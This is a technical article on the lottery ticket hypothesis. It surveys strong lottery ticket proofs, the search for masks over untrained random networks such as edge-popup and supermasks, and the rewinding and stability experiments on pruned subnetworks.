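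Pensia and colleagues also used about 21 random numbers per weight in an experiment. They first trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits with 97.19% accuracy. For each of its 397,000 weights, an optimisation program then searched that weight's random numbers for the subset whose sum was closest to it, aiming for an error below 0.01. The network rebuilt from these sums had the same accuracy. The chosen subsets contained about 3.7 million random numbers in total, a little over nine per weight, and finding them took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The experiment was slightly easier than the theorem's setting, because they tuned the range of the random numbers to the target network.

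### From one weight to a whole network

To approximate a target neuron with d inputs, the mask deletes most of the weights in the wide random layer, so that each hidden neuron receives only one input. Hidden neurons that receive the same input form a group, so there are d groups. Each group approximates one of the target neuron's weights to within ε/d, which keeps the total error below ε.

The next target neuron can use the same groups. Its connections to the hidden neurons have their own random weights and their own part of the mask, so it can choose a different subset from each group. Sharing the hidden neurons lets Pensia and colleagues use a width of about d log d instead of d² log d. Repeating the construction for each layer gives the whole network, with two random layers for each target layer. Because none of the target's matrices can lengthen a vector, an error from one layer does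 not grow as it passes through the next, and the total error is roughly the sum of the errors from the l layers.

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, reached a logarithmic bound at about the same time by a different method. They wanted a mask to be able to build any weight from ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, much as binary digits do. Uniform draws rarely produce the very small numbers this requires, so they drew the weights from a distribution with density proportional to 1/|w|, which covers every order of magnitude equally. Because random numbers aren't exact powers of ½, they used overlapping intervals based on powers of ⅔. They suspected that uniform weights would also work but could not prove it.

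| Proof | Width of the random network | Distribution of initial weights | Weights left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | about d⁵l²/ε² | uniform | about as many as in the target |
| Orseau and colleagues | about d² log(dl/ε) | density proportional to 1/\|w\| | about log(dl/ε) per target weight |
| Pensia and colleagues | about d log(dl/ε) | uniform, normal and many others | a constant fraction of the random network |

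For a target with 10 layers of 100 neurons and an error of 0.01, Orseau and colleagues calculate that the first bound, from Malach and colleagues, requires up to 2 × 10¹⁵ random neurons per target weight, while their own requires at most 630. Each of those neurons connects to 100 neurons below and 100 above, so 630 neurons still have about 126,000 random weights for each target weight.

Orseau and colleagues also analyzed the case without the norm condition on the matrices. Errors can then multiply from layer to layer, and the precision each weight needs grows exponentially with depth. But the number of neurons needed per weight depends only on the logarithm of that precision, so in the same example it rises from 630 to 2,450. The norm condition is therefore a fairly mild restriction for the logarithmic proofs.

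In practice, initial weights also tend to be much smaller than draws from [−1, 1]. Malach and colleagues note that a narrower range works too if the network's output is multiplied by a suitable constant, but pruning alone cannot supply that constant.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position. *Proving the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Convolutional Neural Networks* (da Cunha, Natale and Viennot, 2022) proved that a random convolutional network can, with high probability, be pruned to approximate any convolutional network smaller by a logarithmic factor. *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) covered networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and allowed almost any activation function in place of ReLU.

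All of these proofs rely on deleting individual weights. Deleting whole neurons is much less powerful. Malach and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, deleting neurons is equivalent to using random features, up to a polynomial difference in size, so it has the same exponential difficulty approximating a single ReLU neuron. *Polynomially Over-Parameterized Convolutional Neural Networks Contain Structured Strong Winning Lottery Tickets* gives a positive result for a form of structured pruning, which removes weights in regular blocks, but the random network has to be larger than the target by a polynomial factor instead of a logarithmic one.

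Transformers needed a new argument because of attention. An attention head multiplies the vector for one token by a query matrix W_Q and the vector for another by a key matrix W_K. The inner product of the two results determines how much the first token takes from the second:

score = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ / √(key dimension)

A mask cannot turn a random query matrix into an arbitrary target matrix, because it can only keep each entry or set it to zero. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* by using the fact that the query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ. Each entry of this product is a sum of products of two random weights, so the subset-sum argument applies without extra layers. The same method works for the value and output matrices, which determine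 what information the head passes on.

Their theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded and that each of the target's four matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. The random value and output weights are uniform on [−1, 1]. The query and key weights are uniform on a wider range, from −n^(1/4) to n^(1/4), where n is the key dimension of the random head. With H heads, input dimension d and a bound α on the inputs, the key dimension must satisfy

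n ≥ C · d · log(8Hα³d^(3/2) / ε)

and the value dimension has to meet a similar condition. The error bound does not depend on the number of tokens. In experiments on synthetic data, Otsuka and colleagues found that the error fell exponentially as these dimensions increased.

The theorem requires a key dimension larger than the input dimension d, but attention heads in real language models typically have a key dimension of about 128, while d is in the thousands. The theorem therefore only guarantees that a random head of ordinary size contains heads whose input dimension is far below 128.

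Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers with at least two blocks, but only without normalisation layers, which rescale the activity between steps and are standard in language models. A random two-layer ReLU network replaces the target's single-layer feed-forward part. The logarithm in the size condition now contains powers of d and H whose exponents grow quadratically with the number of blocks, so the required width can too, which matters a lot for models with dozens of blocks. This may be a limitation of the proof rather than of random transformers, but nobody has yet proved a strong lottery ticket theorem that applies to modern language models.

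### How much information a mask can hold

A limit on all these results comes from counting. A mask over N weights holds at most N bits, so a random network of that size has at most 2^N pruned versions. There are 2^(nb) ways to fill in the n weights of a target at b bits each. If each setting computes something different, a random network can contain them all only if

N ≥ nb.

No proof can avoid this, whatever the distribution of the initial weights. Different settings might still compute nearly the same function, so Pensia and colleagues proved a version that allows for approximation. Their targets are linear functions, given by d × d matrices with a spectral norm of at most 1. At least (1/2ε)^(d²) of these are far enough apart that no pruned network comes within ε of two of them. A random network with at least an even chance of containing each target therefore needs at least roughly d² log₂(1/2ε)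 weights. With an error of 0.01, that is about 5.6 random weights for each of the d² target weights. The bound has the same logarithmic dependence on the error as their positive theorem, which leaves little room for improvement for shallow networks.

The limit is especially clear for weights of limited precision, which are what real hardware uses. *Quantization vs Pruning* (Kumar and Natale, 2025) draws on older work about splitting random whole numbers into two groups whose sums differ by a given amount. Suppose we want a subset of n random b-bit numbers to add up exactly to a target of similar size. For large n, there are exponentially many solutions when b/n is below 1 and almost always none when it is above 1. So it takes about b random numbers to reproduce one b-bit number, as counting suggests.

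Using this, Kumar and Natale proved that a pruned network can copy a low-precision target exactly, as long as both networks round the numbers that pass between layers. For a target with precision δ, the random network needs twice the depth and a width of about d log(1/δ), which they show is the best possible order of growth for two-layer networks. In their proof, the chance of failure shrinks only slowly as the network grows. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale later proved that it shrinks exponentially, in a theorem that covers both exact and approximate copies. The theorem assumes ReLU networks, a spectral norm of at most 1 and initial weights drawn uniformly from an evenly spaced grid.

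Kumar and colleagues also describe a 2022 result by Kartik Sreenivasan and colleagues for random weights that can take only two values. Pruning alone can still produce the target network, although the random network has to be deeper as well as wider by logarithmic factors. A two-valued weight carries very little information, so nearly all the information about the target must be in the mask. This makes it hard to describe the subnetwork as one whose initial weights happened to be right.

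Sparse masks hold less information. A mask that keeps a fraction γ of the weights has about H(γ) = −γ log₂ γ − (1 − γ) log₂(1 − γ) bits per weight. This is 1 bit when γ is one half, 0.47 when it is 10% and only 0.08 when it is 1%. Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, show that this is how the cost of sparsity works. They require each subset to have a fixed size and prove that a random network with about

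d² · log²(ld²/ε) / H(γ)

weights per target layer contains a subnetwork with density γ. The other assumptions are those of Pensia and colleagues. Natale and colleagues also prove a lower bound that differs by about one logarithmic factor. By this formula, keeping 1% of the weights instead of half takes a random network about 12 times as large. They also show that the subnetworks of Pensia and colleagues must keep a constant fraction of the random network's weights, because there isn't enough information in a sparser mask. A strong ticket therefore doesn't have to be sparse in the way that Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets are.

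The table applies the counting limit to networks of modern sizes. Its last column is a rough estimate of what the known construction achieves, based on the 21 random numbers per weight in the digit experiment. Covering both signs takes 42 hidden neurons per input. Each neuron has d incoming and d outgoing weights, so the construction needs about 84 random weights for each target weight. The estimate assumes that the random network has the right shape, but real networks don't have that shape.

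| Weights in the random network | Largest target at 16 bits per weight | Largest target at 4 bits per weight | Known construction, error of about 0.01 per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62 million | 250 million | about 12 million |
| 70 billion | 4.4 billion | 17.5 billion | about 830 million |
| 1 trillion | 62 billion | 250 billion | about 12 billion |

So a random network with 70 billion weights plausibly contains any network with a few hundred million weights, but it cannot contain every network of its own size. A network with N weights has 2^N possible masks, while N weights at 16 bits each can be set in 2^(16N) ways. The masks could therefore match at most one in 2^(15N) of the possible networks, where N is 70 billion.

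The counting argument concerns all possible targets, so it does not settle whether a random network contains one network as capable as a trained model of the same size. Trained networks are often compressible. Suppose that an image network keeps its accuracy when 90% of its weights are pruned and the rest are stored at 4 bits each. Recording which weights survive takes 0.47 bits per original weight, and recording their values takes another 0.4. The total is 0.87, which is less than the one bit per weight that a mask can hold. Counting alone therefore does not rule out a copy of this network inside a random one of equal size, although the known constructions would need a much larger random network. If a language model needs 4 bits for nearly every weight, it cannot be compressed this far, and there is no reason to expect a copy in a random network of equal size. The answer depends on how many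 bits it takes to specify some network that does the task, and nobody knows this number for the abilities of large models.

### The theorems start from a good target

These proofs show how to copy a given target network, and they use no task or training data. If a small network can recognise dogs, they guarantee that a large random network contains a subnetwork that does so almost as well, but they guarantee nothing for tasks that no small network can do. In the digit experiment, everything specific to digits came from training the target in the ordinary way, and the subset sums were used only to copy the trained target into the random network.

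In practice nobody has the target network. Kumar and colleagues call it a "proof artifact" and note that finding it is NP-hard, meaning no known fast method works in every case. The mask is just as hard to find. Malach and colleagues show that a fast algorithm for finding the best mask in a random three-layer network would also find nearly the best two-layer network for any data, which is computationally hard under standard assumptions. Results like this concern the worst case. They apply equally to training the weights, which usually works well on real data, so they don't rule out practical methods that learn a mask from data. Natale and colleagues note that such methods seem to work but have not been proven to find these subnetworks reliably. The theorems offer little help with the search, and *Double-Scoring* notes that they don't even indicate what fraction of the weights to keep in each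 layer.

The proofs do not involve SGD. Orseau and colleagues suggest that one of its main roles may be to prune, by driving unneeded weights towards zero until a winning ticket remains. This is a guess, similar to the selection conjecture. But SGD can change every weight by any amount, so it can move one weight to 0.37 directly instead of building that value out of three random paths.

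## Finding untrained subnetworks in practice, and whether masking is a form of training

The existence proofs construct a mask by copying an already trained network. Practical methods don't need a trained network to copy. They freeze the random weights, give each weight an adjustable score that determines whether it is kept, and use labelled examples to adjust the scores, much as ordinary training adjusts weights. The resulting subnetworks perform surprisingly well, which led researchers to debate how much the random network contributes.

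### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) came across the effect in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* while asking why iterative magnitude pruning sets the deleted weights to zero. When they froze those weights at their initial random values instead, the networks did worse except at high levels of pruning. They attributed this to magnitude pruning mostly deleting weights that training was already pushing towards zero, so that setting them to zero completes the change training had begun.

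To test this, they zeroed a deleted weight only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise froze it at its initial value. This worked as well as the standard method at low levels of pruning and better at high ones. Zeroing the same number of deleted weights at random did significantly worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown was worse still.

If choosing a mask moves weights in the direction that training would, a mask alone should make an untrained network somewhat useful. Zhou and colleagues ran one round of magnitude pruning on a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, then reset the remaining weights to their initial values and tested the subnetwork without retraining it. Its accuracy was nearly 40%, compared with 10% for guessing. Keeping only weights that had ended up large without changing sign raised accuracy to about 80%, and replacing each remaining weight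 with a constant of the same sign raised it to as much as 86%. On CIFAR-10, these last two methods gave 24% and 41%. They called masks like these supermasks.

All of these masks came from a trained network. Zhou and colleagues then learned masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of being kept, drew a random mask from these probabilities at every step, and used SGD to adjust them. The masked networks reached up to 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones raised the best results to 98.0% and 76.5%, compared with 97.7% and 78.3% for the same networks with trained weights.

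### The edge-popup algorithm

Ramanujan and colleagues suspected that the random draws were holding the method back, because the program almost never sees the same subnetwork twice and so gets noisy feedback. Their algorithm, edge-popup, picks the mask without any randomness:

1. Draw random weights, freeze them, and give each weight a score.
2. In every layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores and treat the others as zero.
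3. Run a batch of examples through this subnetwork and measure the loss.
4. Update the scores of all the weights, including the deleted ones.
5. Go back to step 2.

The difficulty is in step 4. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the mask exactly as it was, so the true derivative of the loss with respect to the score is almost always zero. Edge-popup gets around this with a trick called the straight-through estimator: when it calculates derivatives, it treats the mask entry as if it were the score itself. For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

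s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u · w

where s is the score, α the step size, L the loss, I_v the total input to v and Z_u the output of u.

The four-weight network from earlier illustrates one step. Its output weight of 2.0 always stays, and the mask keeps whichever of the three hidden weights (0.5, −1.2, 0.8) has the highest score. Their scores are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, so the mask keeps the third. For the input (1, 0, 2), the network outputs 2.0 × 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, but the right answer is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, ∂L/∂I_v is 2.2 × 2.0 = 4.4. At a step size of 0.05, the third score falls by 0.05 × 4.4 × 2 × 0.8 ≈ 0.35, to 0.15. The first falls by 0.11, to 0.29, and the second doesn't change because its input was zero. The first weight now has the highest score, so the mask keeps it instead of the third. The network then outputs 2.0 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is correct.

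Ramanujan and colleagues proved that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays fixed. They did not prove that repeated swaps lead to the best mask, or even to a good one.

The update is also closely related to ordinary training. The factor (∂L/∂I_v) · Z_u is the derivative that SGD would use to change w itself, and edge-popup multiplies it by w. The score therefore rises exactly when an SGD step on the same subnetwork would increase the weight's magnitude, and falls when the step would decrease it. These changes accumulate in the score over successive updates.

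Its best-known result is on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Edge-popup kept 20.6 million of the 69 million random weights in an image network called Wide ResNet-50, and this subnetwork classified 73.3% of the validation images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. But a trained ResNet-50, with 25 million weights, reaches 76.1%, and the Wide ResNet-50 itself reaches 78.1% when trained, 4.8 points more than its untrained subnetwork.

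On the easier CIFAR-10, a sufficiently widened network with six convolutional layers did match its own trained version when the mask kept half the weights. Widening helped even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, so having more weights to choose from is an advantage. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, which is also where the number of possible masks is largest.

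Finding a subnetwork this way doesn't save any training effort. Ramanujan and colleagues ran edge-popup for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the same number they used for ordinary training. Each step needs the same forward and backward calculations, plus a ranking of the scores. The method does save storage, since a random seed and one bit per weight are enough to rebuild the subnetwork.

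### Newer search methods

Edge-popup requires the user to choose what share of the weights each layer keeps. *Double-Scoring* treats this choice as the main obstacle because even a three-layer network with 950 weights allows more than 18 million combinations of shares. In the paper's tests on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4% across different shares.

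The proposed fix is to give every layer twice as many scores as it has weights, so that half the scores belong to no weight. The algorithm ranks all the scores together and keeps only the weights whose scores are in the top half. A layer whose weights score poorly against the extra scores ends up sparse, so nobody has to set its density by hand. Freezing the extra scores at random values hardly changed the result, which suggests that they act as a threshold rather than as additional capacity.

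At equal sparsity, the new method, double-scoring, is about as accurate as edge-popup. On Fashion-MNIST with 90% of the weights deleted, double-scoring reached 78.0% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and only 5,000 training images, they reached 46.7% and 46.2%. The best edge-popup settings from a sweep reached about 57% there by deleting far fewer weights. Double-scoring is mainly more convenient. One run took about 101 seconds on Fashion-MNIST, the same as edge-popup and nearly the same as methods that trained sparse weights for as many epochs.

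Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, avoid the straight-through trick by replacing each yes-or-no mask entry with a gate

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

that can also be partly open. Here μ is a learned number and ε is fresh random noise at every step. The gate's opening varies continuously with μ, so genuine derivatives exist. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes the network towards sparsity, and after the search the method keeps the weights whose μ is above zero.

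Their random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% of its weights deleted, and an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 83.1% with 91.5% deleted. In their comparison, edge-popup has to keep half of the Wide ResNet-50's weights to reach 88%. They call the loss of accuracy minimal, which seems generous because deep trained networks do much better on this dataset.

Good masks can be found without gradients. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (Schönberger, Zorn et al., 2025) evolves a population of 100 masks. The algorithm recombines pairs of good masks, flips random entries in others, adds some new random masks and keeps the best 100, using sparsity to break ties. At the end, it goes through the best mask and removes any remaining weight that the network doesn't need.

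This beat edge-popup on three artificial datasets of points in two dimensions, but not on 8×8-pixel images of digits, where the mask had 5,550 entries. It also takes much more computation than gradient descent. By their run-time formula, a run of 100 generations evaluates 10,000 masks on the whole training set, while 100 epochs of gradient descent take roughly as much computation as 300 such evaluations. Blind search over a mask with billions of entries looks hopeless, although it can optimise measures that have no derivative, which gradient methods can't.

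### Masks over random transformers

Tsayag and Lindenbaum also tested two image transformers, ViT-base and Swin-T, and presented the results as the first strong tickets in transformers. But Shen, Yao and colleagues had already reported a case in language in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021). They used edge-popup on translation models with six encoder and six decoder layers, and measured quality with BLEU, a score based on overlap with human translations.

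The table gives results for which the same source also reports a trained network. Accuracies are percentages unless marked as BLEU.

| Source | Network and data | Weights deleted | Untrained subnetwork | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double-Scoring* | Small fully connected network, Fashion-MNIST | 48% | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| *Double-Scoring* | The same network | 81% | 82.7 | 84.5 |
| Tsayag and Lindenbaum | Small fully connected network, MNIST | 45% | 96 | 97.0 |
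| Tsayag and Lindenbaum | Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80 | 87.3 |
| Schönberger and colleagues | Small fully connected network, 8×8 digits | over 50% | 94.0 | 98.1 |
| Shen and colleagues | Small transformer, German to English | 50% | 29.5 BLEU | 34.7 BLEU |
| Shen and colleagues | Base transformer, English to German | 50% | 17.3 BLEU | 27.5 BLEU |

The gap tends to grow with the difficulty of the task. Shen and colleagues had 129,000 sentence pairs for the first language direction and 4.5 million for the second. The untrained subnetwork reached 85% of the trained model's score in the first direction and 63% in the second. When they used embeddings from a trained model and doubled the width of the random layers, the scores rose to 34.1 and 25.2. These scores are close to those of the trained models, but the experiments with random transformers and trained embeddings showed that trained embeddings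 contain much of the solution.

Otsuka and colleagues applied edge-popup to three sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, using text from Wikipedia. The largest had about 350 million weights. The best subnetworks approached the trained models' loss on next-word prediction. It is unknown whether a mask search would produce anything like a modern language model.

### Where the information comes from

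Wentworth discounts the masking experiments because a mask found with labelled data is itself a product of learning. He thinks Zhou and colleagues' phrase "masking is training" describes the experiments well.

He supports this with a thought experiment in which each pair of connected neurons has several parallel connections instead of one, with weights spaced by powers of two. There might be seven, with weights −1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on down to 1/64. The connections a mask keeps act like a single connection whose weight is the sum of theirs. Keeping ¼ and ⅛ gives 0.375, and keeping −1 as well gives −0.625. Masking these seven connections in different ways can produce every weight from −1 to 63/64 in steps of 1/64.

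A mask can therefore turn this network into any circuit with the same number of neurons, up to rounding. But before masking, the same set of connections joins every pair of neurons, so all the neurons in a layer compute the same thing. It seems wrong to say that the unmasked network already contained a dog detector, just as it seems wrong to say that a box of type contains every novel. The existence proofs use a version of this network with about 21 random numbers in place of these seven regular ones.

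Some practical results closely resemble the thought experiment. In their main setting, Shen and colleagues drew random weights for only one layer and reused them in every layer, each time with a different mask. Translation quality was about the same as with separate random weights for each layer. Because the layers shared the same weights, the differences between them must come from the masks.

*LotteryCodec* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compresses a picture by storing it partly as a mask over a random network, and the receiver rebuilds that network from a shared random seed. Each mask entry takes at most one bit, compared with more than 13 bits for each weight of a trained network that does the same job. The sender also transmits some learned numbers that steer the masked network, so the information about the picture is split between the mask and those numbers. None of it is in the random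 weights, because they were fixed before anyone chose the picture.

A mask can only delete weights, not change their signs or sizes, but this still leaves the search a lot of freedom. That weakens the argument that a mask can succeed only if the original weights were already good. A mask that keeps 30% of 69 million weights can hold about 61 million bits, while the labels of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images amount to at most 13 million bits. In principle, the mask could store every label several times over. Masking can also change the network substantially. If all the weights have equal magnitude, deleting 70% of them moves the weight vector by 84% of its original length.

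A better reply is that the result depends on the distribution of the starting weights as well as the search. Edge-popup reached 73.3% on ImageNet with random weights that had the same magnitude within each layer and differed only in sign. With normally distributed weights of the same variance, the same network reached 68.0%. Otsuka and colleagues multiplied GPT-2's random query and key weights by about 2.8, a factor based on their existence theorem, and edge-popup found better subnetworks in all three model sizes. The loss was lowest near that factor and rose beyond it.

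Schönberger and colleagues report a more extreme case. On points arranged in two concentric circles, edge-popup worked with weights drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] but did no better than guessing with either of the distributions that Ramanujan and colleagues recommend. Schönberger and colleagues leave the cause open, but it may be a lack of biases (constants added to a neuron's total) more than the choice of weights, because they describe random biases only for the uniform version. Without biases, a ReLU network's outputs scale with its input, so it gives the same answer at every distance from the centre in a given direction, and no mask could make it distinguish the inner circle from the outer one.

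The other comparisons show that initial weights matter, but the effect comes from their distribution, including its scale, its shape and how well it survives deletion, rather than from one lucky draw. Almost every draw from a good distribution seems to work about as well as any other. If luck were decisive, results should vary a lot between draws, but on Fashion-MNIST *Double-Scoring* found standard deviations well under one percentage point across three random initialisations.

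The particular random draw still matters in one way, because a mask is fitted to the weights it was learned on. Using the mask therefore requires those same weights, even though they contain no information about the task. Ramanujan and colleagues contrast their masks with earlier networks whose wiring works for almost any single value shared by all the weights. Zhou and colleagues concluded both that masking acts as training and that an untrained network already contains powerful subnetworks. These conclusions are compatible if "contains" only means that a suitable mask exists. The first is the informative one for judging what task information a network contains before it receives any data.

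### Why ordinary training need not find the same subnetwork

Even if a random network contains an excellent untrained subnetwork, SGD may have no way of detecting it. As in the four-weight network, the subnetwork's neurons combine its own signals with inputs from the rest of the network until a mask removes those outside inputs, and these mixtures may have little to do with the task.

A rough calculation shows how quickly the correlation between a neuron's behaviour in the dense network and in the subnetwork falls with depth. It ignores the ReLU and assumes that a mask keeps 30% of the weights in each layer, that all weights have the same magnitude, and that the neurons' outputs vary independently. In the first layer, the kept weights account for 30% of the variance in a neuron's weighted sum, so the correlation is √0.3 ≈ 0.55. In the second layer, the inputs also differ between the two networks,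 and the correlation falls to 0.3. It is about 0.05 after five layers and about 0.002 after ten. Real neurons are not independent, and skip connections would preserve more of the correlation, but a deep subnetwork's behaviour is probably almost undetectable in the dense network's activations.

Edge-popup doesn't have this problem. It switches off the other weights before measuring the loss, so the loss depends only on the subnetwork. SGD on the dense network measures the loss of the whole network, so it strengthens a weight if doing so helps while all the other weights are active. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested a more hopeful view, that every weight belongs to many good and bad subnetworks at once and the gradient measures its contribution to the good ones relative to the bad. Training could then favour useful weights on balance, but it would not single out one hidden subnetwork.

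There is some overlap between what the two searches find. *Double-Scoring* tests a mask chosen by iterative magnitude pruning, which relies only on ordinary weight training, after resetting the surviving weights to their initial values. With 90% of the weights deleted, this untrained subnetwork reached 64% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 9% for a random mask and 78% for edge-popup. Weight training therefore roughly picks out a subnetwork that works untrained. This doesn't show that training used that subnetwork. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the mask records which weights training pushed towards zero, and applying it to the initial weights repeats part of that push.

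## Subnetworks that train well alone, and why large networks need rewinding

The subnetworks that iterative magnitude pruning finds are mediocre classifiers before training. The original hypothesis is about how well they perform once they have been trained on their own. In small image networks, they can match the dense network and sometimes beat it. In larger ones, under the usual training settings, the method generally fails unless the subnetwork starts from weights the dense network reached after some training.

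### The original experiments

Frankle and Carbin started with LeNet-300-100, a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights in every layer, or 10% in the output layer. They measured speed and accuracy at the iteration with the lowest validation loss, as in the formal hypothesis.

With 21% of the weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network. Accuracy was highest with 13.5% left, more than 0.3 percentage points above the dense network. Speed and accuracy fell back to the dense network's level only after many rounds of pruning, when 3.6% of the weights, fewer than 10,000, were left.

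The control networks used the same masks, each with three new random initializations, and learned more slowly as more weights were pruned. Their accuracy fell below the dense network's once 21% of the weights were left, while the tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. LeNet gets about 2% of the digits wrong, so half a point is roughly a quarter of its errors.

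The next three networks had two, four and six convolutional layers and between 1.7 and 4.3 million weights. They were trained on CIFAR-10, and the gains were larger. At best, the tickets reached their lowest validation loss 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 times as fast as the dense networks, and their accuracy was up to 3.4, 3.5 and 3.3 percentage points higher. All three remained more accurate than the dense networks with just over 2% of the weights left.

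The control gave less clear results in these networks. In those with two and four convolutional layers, moderate pruning followed by new random weights left accuracy unchanged or improved it. At those pruning levels, the pattern of connections may account for much of the benefit, and the initial values become important only after heavier pruning.

### Deeper networks and the learning rate

The problems first appeared in two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was VGG-19, with 20 million weights. The other was a 20-layer residual network with only about 270,000 weights. Frankle and Carbin called it ResNet-18, but Frankle and colleagues later pointed out that it was really a ResNet-20.

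Whether these networks had winning tickets depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At the standard initial rate of 0.1, the surviving weights did no better from their initial values than from new random ones. At 0.01 the initial values did help, but the slower rate lowered the dense network's accuracy. The best ResNet-20 tickets at 0.01 reached 89.5%, while the dense network trained at 0.1 reached 90.5%.

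Frankle and Carbin partly closed this gap with warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training. With 10,000 iterations of warm-up to a rate of 0.1, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. ResNet-20 needed warm-up for 20,000 of its 30,000 training iterations and a peak rate of 0.03. Its tickets then reached 90.5% accuracy with 27% of the weights left. Frankle and Carbin found no warm-up schedule that worked for ResNet-20 at a rate of 0.1.

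Zhuang Liu and colleagues had meanwhile reported that pruned networks train well from new random weights, which seemed to contradict the hypothesis. In VGG-19, for example, this worked with up to 80% of the weights deleted. Frankle and Carbin got the same result at that level. They replied that a network with so much spare capacity can lose 80% of its weights without needing lucky initial values, and that the initial values matter only beyond that point. Later researchers therefore test the hypothesis at nontrivial levels of pruning.

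### Training two copies of the same network

SGD is random even when the initial weights are fixed. The program shuffles the training examples, and it usually also crops or flips images at random. Frankle and colleagues suspected that this randomness was behind the failures and devised a test for it:

1. Take the network at iteration k of training, and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, each with a different random order of examples and different random crops and flips. Call the final weights W₁ and W₂.
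3. Measure the error of the networks with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 values of α between 0 and 1.
4. Subtract the average error of the two trained copies from the highest error along this line.

The result is the height of the error barrier between the two copies. If it is below two percentage points, the network counts as stable from iteration k, and the two copies are linearly mode connected. Informally, the two runs ended in the same valley of the loss.

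Two good networks can have a barrier between them. After pruning, the four-weight example from earlier computes w₄ · ReLU(w₁x₁), and the task is to return x₁ when it is positive. The weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₄ = 2 do this perfectly, and so do w₁ = 2 and w₄ = 0.5. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are 1.25 and the network returns about 1.56x₁, which is 56% too large.

Of the five networks that Frankle and colleagues tested under standard settings, only LeNet was stable from initialisation. In the other four, the error midway between the copies rose to the level of random guessing, but all four became stable fairly early in training. The subnetworks also became stable, usually sooner.

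The table gives results for subnetworks at the highest pruning levels where at least one starting point still produces a matching subnetwork. The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the whole training run.

| Network and data | Dense accuracy | Subnetwork, initial weights | Same mask, new random weights | Dense network stable from | Subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
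| LeNet, MNIST | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | the start | the start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 88.5% | 88.8% | iteration 2,000 (3%) | iteration 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | iteration 1,000 (1.5%) | iteration 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 78.1% | 75.7% | 75.5% | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

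The subnetworks that matched the dense network from their initial weights were exactly the stable ones. LeNet's subnetwork was stable and matched, while those of the other four networks were unstable and fell short. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also produced stable, matching subnetworks when Frankle and colleagues used a lower learning rate or warm-up, the changes that had produced tickets in 2018. When they rewound the unstable subnetworks to progressively later iterations, the subnetworks began to match the dense network at about the point where they became stable.

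The rewinding points come early relative to the full training run, but the network has already learned a good deal by then. By epoch 5, ResNet-50 has gone through all 1.28 million training images five times, so a subnetwork rewound to that point does not start close to random initialisation.

Even with rewinding, ResNet-20 needed at least 13.4% of its weights to match its dense accuracy, and VGG-16 needed at least 1.2%. No rewinding point tested was late enough for smaller subnetworks to match. Randomly chosen masks also matched dense accuracy when they kept more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights or more than 16.8% of VGG-16's, so success at those levels is trivial.

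Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which is a possible flaw in the test. Frankle and colleagues checked this in ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training every pair of copies for the full number of steps, whatever the value of k, and found that the barriers hardly changed.

### Whether the small learning rate was a fair test

*Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* raised a different objection, that some early successes depended on poorly trained dense networks, which are easier for a subnetwork to match. The paper repeated the ResNet-20 experiment at three learning rates, training for 160 epochs instead of the original 78 or so. The initial weights had a clear advantage over new random ones at rates of 0.005 and 0.01, but none at 0.1.

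At 0.005, with 91% of the weights deleted, the longer training changed the comparison:

| Training at a rate of 0.005 | Dense network | Subnetwork, initial weights | Same mask, new random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 78 epochs | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
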